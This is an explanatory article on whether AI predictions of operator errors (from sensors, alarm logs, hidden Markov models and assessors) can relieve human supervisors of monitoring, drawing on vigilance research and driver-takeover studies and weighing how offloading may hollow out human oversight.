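# Using AI predictions to relieve human observers of monitoring, and what it does to human oversight

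## What does a human observer do, and what would a prediction take over?

In human oversight, a person watches a system or another person and has the knowledge and power to correct or stop them. Air traffic control supervisors, guards watching security cameras and engineers in power-plant control rooms all do this. They mostly wait, with no reason to intervene for long stretches, but when something goes wrong they may have only seconds to notice. AI systems can now use sensor readings and activity logs to forecast what the person or machine running a task is about to do and how likely it is to go badly, so they could take over some of the watching. Whether that would improve oversight or weaken it depends a good deal on what the human observer was doing before.

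In a hypothetical control room, six *operators* drive delivery vans over a wireless link, each using a wheel, pedals and screens that show the van's camera feed. A supervisor, the *observer*, can see all six feeds, talk to any operator and order any van to stop. A program, the *predictor*, uses each operator's steering, braking and eye movements to estimate the chance that they will make a serious error in the next thirty seconds, and displays that number beside their feed. If the observer stops scanning all six feeds and watches only the one with the high number, they are *offloading* part of the monitoring to the predictor.

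Parts of this room already exist. Germany has allowed remote driving from control centres on public roads since 1 December 2025, in a five-year trial, according to *Germany*, a briefing on the new rules by the law firm Bird & Bird. The law treats the remote driver as the driver of the vehicle. The supervisor and the error forecast are invented for this example. Air traffic control comes closest to the full arrangement, because a controller handles the traffic while a supervisor oversees the room. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviewed 34 studies that tried to measure or predict lapses of attention in this kind of work. According to the review, the controller and the supervisor can both miss such lapses, and the logs may not record them. Real-time monitoring of controllers might catch them, but nobody has yet built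 it into operational safety systems systematically.

The operator can be software rather than a person. *Remote Operation*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes automated vehicles that call a remote assistant when they meet something unclear, such as a double-parked delivery van. Findings about monitoring people may not apply to monitoring software, which can fail in quite different ways.

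### Five steps, and where a forecast fits

Suppose van four is approaching a parked lorry. The supervisor has the feed in view (watching) and sees the van drift towards the kerb (noticing). The driver has been correcting later and later all afternoon, so the supervisor judges that the van will probably clip the lorry (anticipating). The supervisor then chooses whether to speak to the driver, stop the van or leave the driver to sort it out (deciding), and carries out that choice (intervening).

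*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle as a control loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. It separates a task layer, where the work gets done, from an oversight layer, which monitors the task layer and acts on it. The predictor belongs to the oversight layer, so when it fails, the oversight has failed, even if all six drivers are doing fine. According to Gaube and colleagues, good monitoring requires that relevant cues are available and that the observer detects them and reads them correctly. Intervention requires someone with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is still possible in the time left.

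*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard scheme for deciding how much of this to automate. It splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For choosing and acting, the paper uses a ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries that option out if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without any human involvement.

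Parasuraman and colleagues place prediction, the extrapolation of incoming data into the future, in the analysis stage. In principle, then, a forecast takes over only the anticipating, and the supervisor still decides and intervenes.

A prediction rarely leaves all the watching and noticing to the supervisor. Even a number beside each feed steers where the supervisor looks. If the program sounds an alarm above some threshold, whoever set the threshold has decided, perhaps months earlier, which situations deserve a human's attention. The supervisor still decides every case that reaches them, but many never do. Parasuraman and colleagues remark that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and a forecast can do this without taking any action itself.

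### Why watching is hard

The case for handing monitoring over to AI rests on how badly people do it. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British radar operators in patrol aircraft were missing German submarines. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, recount how he examined the operators' working conditions and then reproduced them in a laboratory. He published his results in 1948.

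In Mackworth's Clock Test, a six-inch pointer moved around a white face in equal steps, one per second, and participants had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev writes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* that there were 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one in every hundred movements. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Others did the two-hour watch with an added task. One group was also waiting for instructions by telephone. Another had a second display showing an aircraft that would enter a supposed danger zone after an hour, and was told beforehand to expect more signals then.

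Detection dropped sharply after the first half-hour and stayed low. This fall in detection of rare events as a watch goes on is called the *vigilance decrement*. A break restored performance completely. Waiting for the telephone call made people perform worse overall, but they improved as soon as it came, with a message to try harder. The danger-zone briefing had no effect. Shalev attributes the improvement after the call to the encouragement in the message. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, classes the call as a salient interruption, and notes that feedback on performance also helped but urging people to be especially attentive did not. The difference matters for alarm design because an alarm interrupts people but does not usually encourage them.

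The same review reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, detections fell from near 85% to about 75%. In the other two, they fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, one after 80 minutes and the other after two hours. These are large losses on tasks that people can usually do for five minutes. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* cites follow-up work in which the decline began within five minutes when the task was demanding enough.

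Psychologists still disagree about what goes wrong. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that watchers grow more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, J. Mackworth and Taylor found that watchers get worse at telling signals from non-signals, and Jerison and Pickett suspected that people stop attending to the display. How much a predictor would help depends on which of these is happening. An alarm can bring back an observer's attention, but it does much less for someone who is looking at the right screen and can no longer tell what is wrong with it.

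Researchers also disagree about what causes the decrement. As Hemmerich and colleagues explain, according to overload theories, sustained watching is hard work that exhausts limited mental resources, while according to underload theories, it is boring, so attention drifts. Taking work away from the observer should help if overload theories are right, but could make the observer worse if underload theories are. There is evidence on both sides. One recent study found a marked decrement under low and high load but none in between, though later work has not always reproduced that result.

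Some researchers doubt that the decrement matters much outside the laboratory. Hancock has argued that it comes from forcing people to do artificial monitoring tasks, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading, a task with real stakes, in which the ability to detect signs of cancer did not decline. They still disagree with Hancock, because studies of automated driving and military surveillance show that people miss more as time passes. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* adds air traffic control, nuclear plants and airport baggage screening to these examples. The mammogram result is a good reason not to assume that every observer gets worse over time, but automation keeps producing jobs that resemble Mackworth's clock. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how automation turns active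 controllers into passive supervisors of machines that very rarely fail.

### What counts as load

Offloading is meant to lower the observer's *cognitive load*, the share of a person's limited attention and working memory that a task uses. Load is easy to confuse with vigilance and fatigue. Aich and colleagues define workload as the demand a task makes at a given moment, vigilance as the detection of signals over a long period, and fatigue as a cumulative loss of capacity that damages both.

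The most common measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. The ratings are combined into a score from 0 to 100. The questionnaire is easy to administer and captures how the work felt, but it relies on people's memory of the task.

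A secondary task is a small extra job that a person does alongside the main one, such as pressing a button whenever a light flashes. Slow or missing presses suggest that the main task is using up attention, but they can also suggest that the person's attention has drifted. In a 1958 experiment that *The vigilance decrement* describes, Jenkins had people respond to light flashes while watching a Mackworth clock. As the session went on, they missed more signals and pressed the button more slowly, though the clock had not become harder to monitor.

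Physiological signals can be recorded without interrupting the observer's work. Researchers measure heart rate, blinking, pupil size, and brain activity through scalp electrodes, and infer workload from them. One system in the review by Aich and colleagues classified workload with 75% accuracy, in a simulator with 12 participants. The review also warns that underloaded controllers disengage and overloaded ones lose precision, and that current monitoring does not reliably distinguish the two. A lower workload score after offloading is therefore some evidence of relief, but not evidence that the observer is watching any better.

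### In the loop and on the loop

A person is *in the loop* when the process cannot go forward without them, as at level 5 of the ten-point scale, where the computer waits for approval. They are *on the loop* when the process runs by itself while they watch and can step in, which is closer to level 6. The supervisor of the six vans is on the loop, since the vans keep moving without approval.

Having a human in the loop guarantees little oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes people whose whole job is to approve decisions that a computer has already made. They add "a veneer of human oversight" to a process that is effectively automatic. The paper also describes a more distant role, which it classes as passive oversight. In this role, software looks for anomalies and alerts a human, who is not continuously involved but can intervene after an alert. Offloading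 monitoring to AI predictions moves the supervisor towards this role. A supervisor who offloads a little still scans the feeds and uses the forecast as a hint, while one who offloads a lot does other work until an alarm sounds.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

How much monitoring the predictor can safely take over depends on three numbers. The *base rate* is how often failures occur. *Sensitivity* is the share of failures that the predictor flags. (In vigilance research, the word instead means an observer's ability to tell signals from non-signals.) The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal cases that the predictor flags.

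Suppose the predictor scores 10,000 stretches of driving, and the driver makes a serious error in 100 of them, a base rate of 1%. The predictor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, both invented for the example.

| | Driver makes an error | Driver makes no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor flags it | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Predictor does not flag it | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
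| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The supervisor now has to check 585 stretches instead of 10,000, and these include 90 of the 100 errors. But only about 15% of the flagged stretches contain an error. If errors were ten times rarer, the same predictor would catch 9 of 10 and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be real. The same happens with any detector that raises false alarms: the rarer the event, the smaller the share of flags that are real.

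The unflagged row is more worrying. Before the predictor was added, one stretch in a hundred contained an error, compared with about one in 940 of the stretches it does not flag. A supervisor who keeps watching these stretches has a harder task than any version of the clock test Mackworth set. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied how often signals appeared, from 2% to 36% of trials. *The vigilance decrement* reports that people detected a larger share of the signals when they were more common. If that pattern holds at much lower rates, a human is less likely to catch the errors that a better predictor misses.

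### Two claims

One claim about offloading is that it frees the observer for better judgement. People are poor at long watches, and a program does not get bored. A supervisor who no longer has to scan six feeds can spend the time on work that needs a person, such as figuring out why van four is drifting and whether stopping it in traffic would be worse. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can reduce harm. The human can take over when the system fails, detect its errors and decide whether to override it, or combine with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. The most hopeful version of the claim is that the observer and predictor together achieve the third.

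The opposing claim is that offloading leaves oversight in name only. The supervisor sees little beyond what the program flags, loses the feel for how each driver normally drives, and may slip into automation complacency, which means checking an automated aid less than its error rate warrants. The supervisor still has the job title and the stop button, still gets the blame when a van hits something, and in some settings still has a legal duty of human oversight, such as the one in the EU's AI Act. Gaube and colleagues call the result "the illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

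Both claims could be true of the same control room. The supervisor might handle the 90 flagged errors better than before but have almost no chance of handling the other 10. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how serious those 10 are, and on whether the supervisor, after a quiet month of trusting the program's predictions, could still take control of a van it had rated as safe.

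## How does an AI system predict what an operator will do?

Developers record operators during many stretches of work, note how each one turned out, and fit a statistical model that links the recordings to the outcomes. Given a new recording, the model returns a probability. What that probability means depends on what the developers count as an outcome. For example, a program that forecasts crashes and a program that forecasts how a human rater would score the driver can use the same cameras, and their developers may describe both as predicting readiness.

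### From recording to probability

To forecast serious errors in the van control room, the predictor might track where each driver is looking, where their hands are, their heart rate, and every movement of the wheel and pedals. In a chemical plant, it is more likely to use the alarm log and the operator's clicks, because few people want to wear sensors through a night shift.

Raw signals, such as an eye tracker's 120 readings a second, arrive too fast to be of much use. The program therefore takes a *time window*, such as the last ten seconds, and summarizes it in a few dozen numbers called *features*, including average heart rate, the share of time the driver's eyes were on the road, and the number of steering corrections. A long window can obscure a sudden change, such as the driver picking up a phone, but a short one contains very little heart-rate data, since a resting heart beats only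 three or four times in three seconds.

Each past window also needs a *label*, a record of what happened next. The developers have to decide what counts as a serious error, and the model learns to predict errors that fit their definition.

One of the simplest models is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

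The x's are the features and the b's are the weights, which training adjusts until the probabilities fit the labelled cases as closely as possible. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 2 gives about 88%, and −2 gives about 12%.

Finally, someone has to choose a threshold for the alarm. Lowering it raises both the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. If serious errors follow only one window in a hundred, a well-calibrated model will hardly ever predict a probability as high as 50%, so an alarm set at that threshold would rarely sound.

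Developers test the model on cases that they kept out of training. Ideally, they keep out all the data from some people. If the same driver appears in both the training and the test data, the model can score well by learning that driver's habits, which won't help it predict what a new driver will do.

### Taking over from a self-driving car

In conditionally automated driving, the driver can read or text until the car meets something it cannot handle and issues a *takeover request*. The driver then has a few seconds to take control. If the car could predict how well the takeover would go, it could warn the driver earlier or pull over instead of handing back control.

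Early work relied heavily on students in simulators. *Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) pooled two experiments in which students played a memory game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. Occasionally, at a construction zone or on a curve with no lane markings, a voice said "Takeover", the automation switched off, and the student had to drive. The analysis covered 828 takeovers by 129 people. The predictions used data on gaze, heart rate and skin conductance (which rises with sweating, and so with stress), and on the oncoming traffic, the manoeuvre required and the time available.

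The researchers labelled a takeover as bad if it ended in a collision, or if the student reacted very slowly, accelerated or braked very hard, wandered in the lane or came very close to an obstacle. For most of these measures, "very" meant more than two standard deviations above the average. This gave 109 bad takeovers and 719 good ones. Apart from the collisions, a bad takeover was one that went much worse than other students' did, and a driving examiner might have set different thresholds.

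The best of six models was a random forest of 300 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. The algorithm grows each tree from a different random sample of cases and chooses each question from a small random set of features. The trees vote, and the share voting "bad" can serve as the probability. Du and colleagues tried windows from 1 to 30 seconds long and recommended 3 seconds, although several longer windows did about as well. In each round of testing, they tested the model on about 13 people whose data had not been used to train it.

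The random forest had an accuracy of 84.3% but an F1 score of only 64.0%. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. Since 719 of the 828 takeovers were good, a program that always predicted "good" would have been more accurate, at 86.8%, without identifying any of the bad takeovers.

F1 makes this kind of failure visible. It combines precision, the share of flags that are real, with recall, which is another name for sensitivity:

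F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for bad takeovers does not count correctly predicted good takeovers, so a model cannot raise it by getting the easy cases right. High precision also cannot make up for very low recall. A model with 90% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of only 18%.

Even 64.0% probably flatters this forest. Du and colleagues report a precision of 64.5% and a recall of 63.9%. If those figures described the bad takeovers alone, the accuracy would have come out at about 91%. They do match the reported accuracy if they are averages over the good and bad classes, in which case the counts must have been roughly these:

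| | Bad takeover | Good takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts bad | 39 | 60 | 99 |
| Model predicts good | 70 | 659 | 729 |
| Total | 109 | 719 | 828 |

On this reconstruction, the model flagged only about 36% of the bad takeovers, so an observer who looked only at flagged cases would miss nearly two-thirds of the bad ones. The flags would still help an observer decide where to look first, because about 39% of the flagged takeovers went badly, compared with 13% overall.

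It is also unclear how much the forest's predictions depended on the drivers themselves. Using only the traffic, the manoeuvre and the time available, it had an F1 score of 61.1%. Adding the gaze, heart and skin measurements raised that by less than three percentage points, though accuracy rose more, from 75.8% to 84.3%. Some takeovers are harder than others, so a model can predict the outcome fairly well from the situation alone.

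A year later, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2021) reported much higher figures in *DeepTake*. Their system predicted whether a driver would take over with 96% accuracy. It predicted whether the takeover would happen in under 2.6 seconds, in over 6.1 seconds or in between with 93% accuracy, and its quality, on a three-level scale, with 83% accuracy. The corresponding F1 scores, weighted by the size of each class, were 93%, 87% and 78%. The model was a small neural network that used data from the ten seconds before each takeover request. Besides gaze, heart rate and skin conductance, its inputs included the car's speed and position, the driver's current distraction, and questionnaires about stress and workload.

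The paper's roughly 2 million observations are sensor readings from only 17 drivers in 765 takeover situations. Each driver sat at a desktop simulator and went through 45 situations in about an hour, including false alarms and hazards with no alarm, and would soon expect trouble every minute or so. On a real road, a driver might go weeks without a takeover request, and the readings could look quite different in the ten seconds before it. The neural network's advantage over other methods was also uneven. In predicting takeover quality, it scored 83%, while a method that combines decision trees scored 82%.

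Each team tested its models on data from the experiments that had supplied the training data. Du and colleagues describe a harder test, from a 2018 study by Gold, Happee and Bengler. The researchers fitted regression equations to 753 takeovers from six simulator experiments, then checked them against 729 takeovers from five others. The equations predicted takeover time and the probability of a crash accurately, and braking moderately well. Their inputs were facts such as the time available, the traffic, the driver's age and what the driver had been doing, with no data from body sensors.

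### Using human ratings as the label

Bad takeovers are rare, so a model has few examples to learn from. Human opinions are easier to collect, and Nachiket Deo and Mohan Trivedi used them for the *Observable Readiness Index*, a score for how ready a driver looks to take over.

Greer, Deo and colleagues explain how the index works in *Safe Control Transitions*. Human raters watch two-second video clips from inside the car and score the driver's readiness from 1 to 5. The researchers normalise the scores and interpolate between them so that every moment of the video has a rating, then train a model to predict that rating from the video alone.

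One network in the model finds the driver's eyes and hands in each frame. Others sort the gaze into five zones, such as the road ahead, the lap and the infotainment screen, and classify where each hand is and what it is holding. A recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next, then turns the last two seconds of these classifications into a predicted rating. Pakdamanian and colleagues report an average error of 0.449 on the five-point scale for Deo and Trivedi's original model.

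Greer and colleagues tested a four-camera version of the model on about ten hours of slow motorway traffic, with three drivers and 295 pretend takeovers. A safety co-passenger triggered each alarm, and the driver only had to look up and put their hands on the wheel, because switching off the automation would have been dangerous. Gaze alone predicted the ratings better than gaze and hands together. The researchers suspect this was because their hand classifiers were not accurate enough and the cameras often had a poor view of the hands.

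The researchers also checked whether the index was related to how people drove. On a test track in Iowa, more than 100 people sat in a Tesla that actually handed back control. Drivers with a lower readiness score tended to change speed more and drift further from the centre of the lane over the next five seconds, but the correlations were so weak that the researchers called the link inconclusive. This was partly because some drivers braked to a halt, which counts as a large change of speed even if it was sensible.

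A low error on this index therefore means that the model imitates human raters well. That is attractive for offloading, since the predictor would replace a human observer's impression of the driver. But the model will also learn the raters' mistakes. If they all rate a driver who is staring blankly at the road as ready, the predictor will too.

### Alarm logs and control rooms

Process plants already record alarms and operators' actions, so a predictor there may need no cameras or wearable sensors. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, and analysed data from 87 of them. Each participant handled three faults of increasing difficulty. The first two required them to restore the pressure in a tank without a shutdown, and the third required them to stop a reactor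 from overheating. The predictor's task was to predict whether they failed.

The features included how many alarms went off, how many the participant acknowledged, how many process displays they opened and how long they took to respond. The model also used the type of fault and the support tools available, which differed between four groups.

The most accurate model was a variant of naive Bayes. Plain naive Bayes starts with the overall rate of failure and multiplies in the evidence from each feature, as if the features had nothing to do with one another:

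P(failure | x₁, x₂, …) ∝ P(failure) × P(x₁ | failure) × P(x₂ | failure) × …

It does the same for success and scales the two results so that they add up to 1. A variant, tree-augmented naive Bayes, also allows a feature to depend on one other feature. This makes sense in a control room, where the number of alarms an operator acknowledges depends on how many there are.

Amazu and colleagues validated the model on 1,000 random splits of the data, each with the same proportion of failures. At a threshold of 50%, its accuracy averaged 89.5%. It predicted 77.8% of the failures, and 83.8% of its predictions of failure were correct. Failures made up about 28% of the test cases, so always predicting success would have been right about 72% of the time.

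A tougher comparison is with a rule that looks only at the fault. The paper estimates that participants almost always coped with the easiest fault, usually coped with the middle one, and failed nearly two-thirds of the time with the hardest. Predicting failure for the hardest fault and success for the other two would therefore be right about 82% of the time. Adding information about what the operator did, and with what tools, raises accuracy by seven or eight percentage points.

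The test was also easier than live prediction would be. The most informative feature was the number of alarms over the whole run. An operator who is losing control of a plant sets off more alarms, so much of the failure has already happened by the time the count is complete, and the result is closer to recognising a failure afterwards than to forecasting one. The paper also does not mention keeping each person's three runs together when splitting the data, so the model may have trained on some of the people in its test set. A supervisor would need a prediction from the first few minutes of the log, about an operator who was not in the training data. How quickly the participant first reacted, which would be known early, did not help to predict failure.

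In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict nuclear plant operators' *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Researchers can measure it by freezing a simulation and quizzing the operators, or by asking them afterwards to rate their own awareness.

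The team started with 212 reports of incidents at Chinese nuclear plants between 2007 and 2021. Five experts scored each incident on 11 factors, including training, stress, teamwork and the quality of the displays. The team used these scores and further expert judgements to build a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that a program updates at each time step. Stress and attention at one moment affect stress and attention at the next, and all the factors affect the probability that the operator still understands the plant's condition accurately.

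They then ran a simulated accident, a ruptured tube in a steam generator, with 41 participants, 33 of them licensed operators. They estimated stress from skin conductance and attention from pupil size. A separate neural network predicted the participants' ratings of their own awareness from the 11 factors, with an average error of 13.8% for overall awareness. The researchers validated the network by testing it on each case after training it on all the others. It did much worse at following the factors as they changed over time, with an error of about 45%.

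The evidence that the Bayesian network tracks awareness is weak. Its estimate fell from 0.778 to 0.762 during the accident. The quiz scores fell in parallel but were about 0.016 higher, so the gap between the estimate and the measurement was as large as the change the network was supposed to detect. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the self-ratings and the network's estimates (p = 0.385) and concluded that the two were statistically equivalent. But a test on only 14 values could easily have missed a real difference.

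Self-ratings are also a flawed label for a safety system, because operators don't know what they have overlooked. An operator who has missed a falling pressure reading may rate their awareness as excellent, and a model that predicts ratings perfectly would repeat that error.

### Hidden Markov models and unusual behaviour

A system can avoid labels by learning what normal work looks like and detecting departures from it. Boussemart's MIT doctoral thesis, *Predictive Models of Procedural Human Supervisory Control Behavior* (2011), did this for people directing several unmanned vehicles at once. Such work follows procedures, so the next action is fairly predictable from the previous one.

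The thesis uses *hidden Markov models*. These assume that the operator is always in one of a few states, which nobody can observe directly, and that each state makes some actions more likely than others. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a van driver is either attentive or distracted, and that every five seconds the program records whether the latest steering correction was on time or late. An attentive driver has a 10% chance of being distracted at the next step, and a distracted driver has a 30% chance of becoming attentive again. These are the *transition probabilities*. Attentive drivers correct late 10% of the time, and distracted drivers 60% of the time. These are the *emission probabilities*.

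Say there is a 10% chance that the driver is distracted. Before the next correction arrives, that chance becomes 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16. Then the driver corrects late. The probability of being attentive and correcting late is 0.84 × 0.1 = 0.084, and the probability of being distracted and correcting late is 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.096. The chance that the driver is distracted is now 0.096 / (0.084 + 0.096), or about 53%. If the next correction is also late, the same calculation gives 81%.

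In general, if αₜ(j) is the probability of everything observed up to time t together with the operator being in state j at that time, then

αₜ(j) = bⱼ(oₜ) × Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(i) aᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and bⱼ(oₜ) is the probability of the latest observation in state j.

The same arithmetic shows how surprising an action is. In the example, the model gave the first late correction a probability of 0.084 + 0.096 = 0.18. Multiplying such probabilities over a series of actions gives the probability of the series. If that probability is far lower than usual for a series of that length, the operator is behaving in a way that was rare in the model's training data, and the program can alert the supervisor.

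The training algorithm learns the states from recorded actions, without anyone having to define them. It starts with random probabilities, works out which states are likely to have produced each action, re-estimates the probabilities from that, and repeats until they barely change. Boussemart trained models with different numbers of states and chose between them using a score that rewards a good fit but penalises complexity.

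The main single-operator data came from 48 people who each spent ten minutes directing simulated aircraft and underwater vehicles towards targets. The best model had eight states, which were clusters of activity such as selecting one type of vehicle on the map or dealing with its targets. None corresponded to anything like "distracted". A researcher has to name each state by looking at the actions it tends to produce.

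Boussemart tested the predictions by having the model rank the possible next actions. The model scored 100 points if the operator's actual next action was ranked first, 90 if it was second, and so on, down to a minimum of 50. The eight-state model averaged 83, the score it would get if the actual action were always ranked second or third. On a simpler planning task with ten students, a five-state model averaged 88.

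A basic hidden Markov model represents durations poorly. If a distracted driver has a 70% chance of staying distracted at each step, the chance of staying distracted for n more steps is 0.7ⁿ, which shrinks by the same proportion with each step. Real activities often have a typical length, so the thesis also uses hidden *semi*-Markov models, which learn how long operators usually stay in each state. This could matter a great deal to a supervisor, because an operator who has frozen produces no new actions that the basic model could score as unlikely.

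An alert from either model means only that the behaviour is unusual. As Boussemart points out, an operator may respond well to a new situation and still set off the alert, so the supervisor has to judge whether anything is wrong. Missed problems are harder to notice. If everyone in the training data took the same shortcut in a procedure, the model will treat it as normal and it won't set off an alert.

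### Assessors for AI operators

Developers can run an AI operator on thousands of test cases and record which ones it gets right. They can then train a second model, called an *assessor*, on those results. The assessor takes a new case, sometimes with a description of the AI system, and estimates the probability that the system will succeed on it. It can do this before the system starts.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, discusses using assessors for early rejection, in which the assessor turns away cases that the operator would probably get wrong. Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 customer requests and would fail on 200 of them. An assessor with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would reject 120 of those 200, along with 80 requests that the system would have handled correctly. People would deal with the 200 rejected requests,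 and the AI system would deal with the other 800, of which it would get 80 wrong. Its failure rate would fall from 20% to 10%. (These numbers are invented too.)

Data is much easier to collect here than in the driving studies because nobody has to recruit students or stage accidents. If the test cases have an answer key, the labels also do not depend on anyone's opinion. For work without an answer key, such as giving advice or carrying out a long project, someone has to decide what counts as success, and the assessor will learn that person's standards.

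Assessors can also become less accurate under distribution shift, when new cases differ from those in the training data. A new route or vehicle might cause this for a human driver, while an AI operator can itself change overnight when its developers release an update. The assessor's probabilities are then based on the old version, and the developers need to rerun the test cases to find out whether those probabilities are still accurate.

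## Do AI systems predict operators better than people do?

Du and colleagues' takeover model was right 84% of the time. To decide whether to use such a model, the manager of the van control room also needs to know how often supervisors watching the same drivers would be right. The model would be less accurate than supervisors who were right 95% of the time, but if they were right only 60% of the time, even a mediocre model might be worth having. Researchers often leave out the human figure and compare their methods only with one another, as in *Comparative analysis of machine-learning methods for prediction of pilot performance*, a paper on how pilots cope when startled.

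### How well people predict

*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) measured how well people can predict whether someone else's attempt at a task will succeed. The task was Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags before time runs out. The 119 participants, all students, first played 30 rounds themselves. About one attempt in ten succeeded, and most participants never landed.

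They then watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI system and 20 by a trained human player. Each recording stopped at a random point between 50% and 75% of the way through, and the participant guessed whether the ship would land safely. Participants could earn money for correct guesses but weren't told which guesses were correct. The researchers chose the recordings so that each player landed safely in 60% of them. Only some participants knew which player they were watching.

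| Correct guesses | AI landings that succeeded | AI landings that failed | All AI landings | Human landings that succeeded | Human landings that failed | All human landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant knew who was flying | 61.6% | 54.2% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| Participant did not know | 58.6% | 57.5% | 58.2% | 65.6% | 66.2% | 65.8% |

The figures for all landings are averages weighted by the 60/40 split. In the first row, for example, 0.6 × 61.6 + 0.4 × 54.2 = 58.6.

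Saying "success" every time would have scored 60% on the AI landings, slightly better than the participants did, but it would have caught no failures. Participants who knew who was flying caught 54% of the AI system's failures, with a false-alarm rate of 38%, so their guesses contained some information. For the human player, they caught 66% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 30%. But an observer who stepped in whenever they expected the AI system to fail would have been right only 48% of the time. That is not much better than stepping in at random, which would have been right 40% of the time because 40% of the AI system's landings failed.

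The AI system was harder to predict because it flew strangely. It tended to steer outside the flags and then slide along the ground to the landing pad, while people usually steadied the ship over the middle and came down. Telling participants whether a person or the AI system was flying made no detectable difference, so Kandul and colleagues attribute the difference in predictability to the style of flying rather than to participants' beliefs about AI. A supervisor who switches from human drivers to automated vans could likewise find the vans harder to predict, even if they crash no more often than the drivers did.

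The participants did not notice the gap. When the researchers asked how many landings they had predicted correctly, they gave about the same number for both players. Those who had landed more often in the practice rounds were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate. Their confidence was about two percentage points higher for every ten points of landing success. Operating skill could still help an observer, because most participants never landed and even the best were far from expert.

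Kandul's participants never saw how the runs ended, and that feedback might have helped them. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* describes work by Bansal and colleagues on the conditions in which an automated aid makes mistakes. People's performance with the aid depended on how simple those conditions were, and on whether the aid failed every time they arose or only sometimes. An observer who sees how each run ends has some chance of learning a simple, consistent pattern of failure.

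People's sense of how predictable a system is can also be wrong in ways that experience does not fix. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 online workers to predict how a program would classify the sentiment of sentences, and to rate how predictable they found it. When the researchers added randomness to the program's scores for individual words, people's predictions got worse, but they rated the program as just as predictable. People found the program more predictable when it highlighted the influential words than when it showed the same information as a bar chart, but their predictions were no better.

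How well participants felt they could predict the program barely correlated with how well they did predict it (r = 0.05), although a statistical model that accounted for trust and other factors found a modest link. In the same model, people who trusted the program more predicted it less accurately. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own reading of each sentence and mistook this for an understanding of the program. A supervisor could make the same mistake with a van by working out what they would do at the junction and assuming the software will do the same.

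A correct prediction is useless if it comes too late, so timing matters as much as accuracy. In *The PREVENTION Challenge*, Quintanar, Izquierdo and colleagues (2020) showed 72 people clips of motorway traffic near Madrid with one car outlined in red. They pressed a key as soon as they thought the car was about to change lanes. Each person saw 30 clips, and in a third of them the car stayed in its lane. Participants made about three mistakes each, mostly on cars that drifted a little but stayed in their lane. On average they pressed the key 1.2 seconds after the manoeuvre began and 1.7 seconds before the middle of the car's rear crossed the line. People with more than two years' driving experience did best, and people without a licence did worst.

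Quintanar and colleagues conclude that people cannot systematically anticipate a lane change. The researchers marked the start of each manoeuvre as the moment the indicator came on or the car's path first changed. Their conclusion is a little too strong, because they could find that moment by going through the recording frame by frame, whereas the participants had to notice the same sign in a moving picture and then press a key.

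### Machines against people

The PREVENTION footage would be suitable for comparing drivers with software, but only if both had to answer at the same moment. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, points out that the usual lane-change prediction task gives a model footage until just before the middle of the car's rear reaches the line. By then the lane change is nearly half finished. A model could score very well on this task and still recognize lane changes more than a second later than an ordinary driver.

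Ziaeetabar, Pomp and colleagues (2020) measured people and a program on the same scale in *Human and Machine Action Prediction Independent of Object Information*, and the program did better. In virtual reality, 49 people watched a hand perform one of ten actions, such as cutting, stirring or pushing, and pressed a button as soon as they knew which it was. Plain cubes replaced the hand and every object, so nobody could guess "cutting" by seeing a knife.

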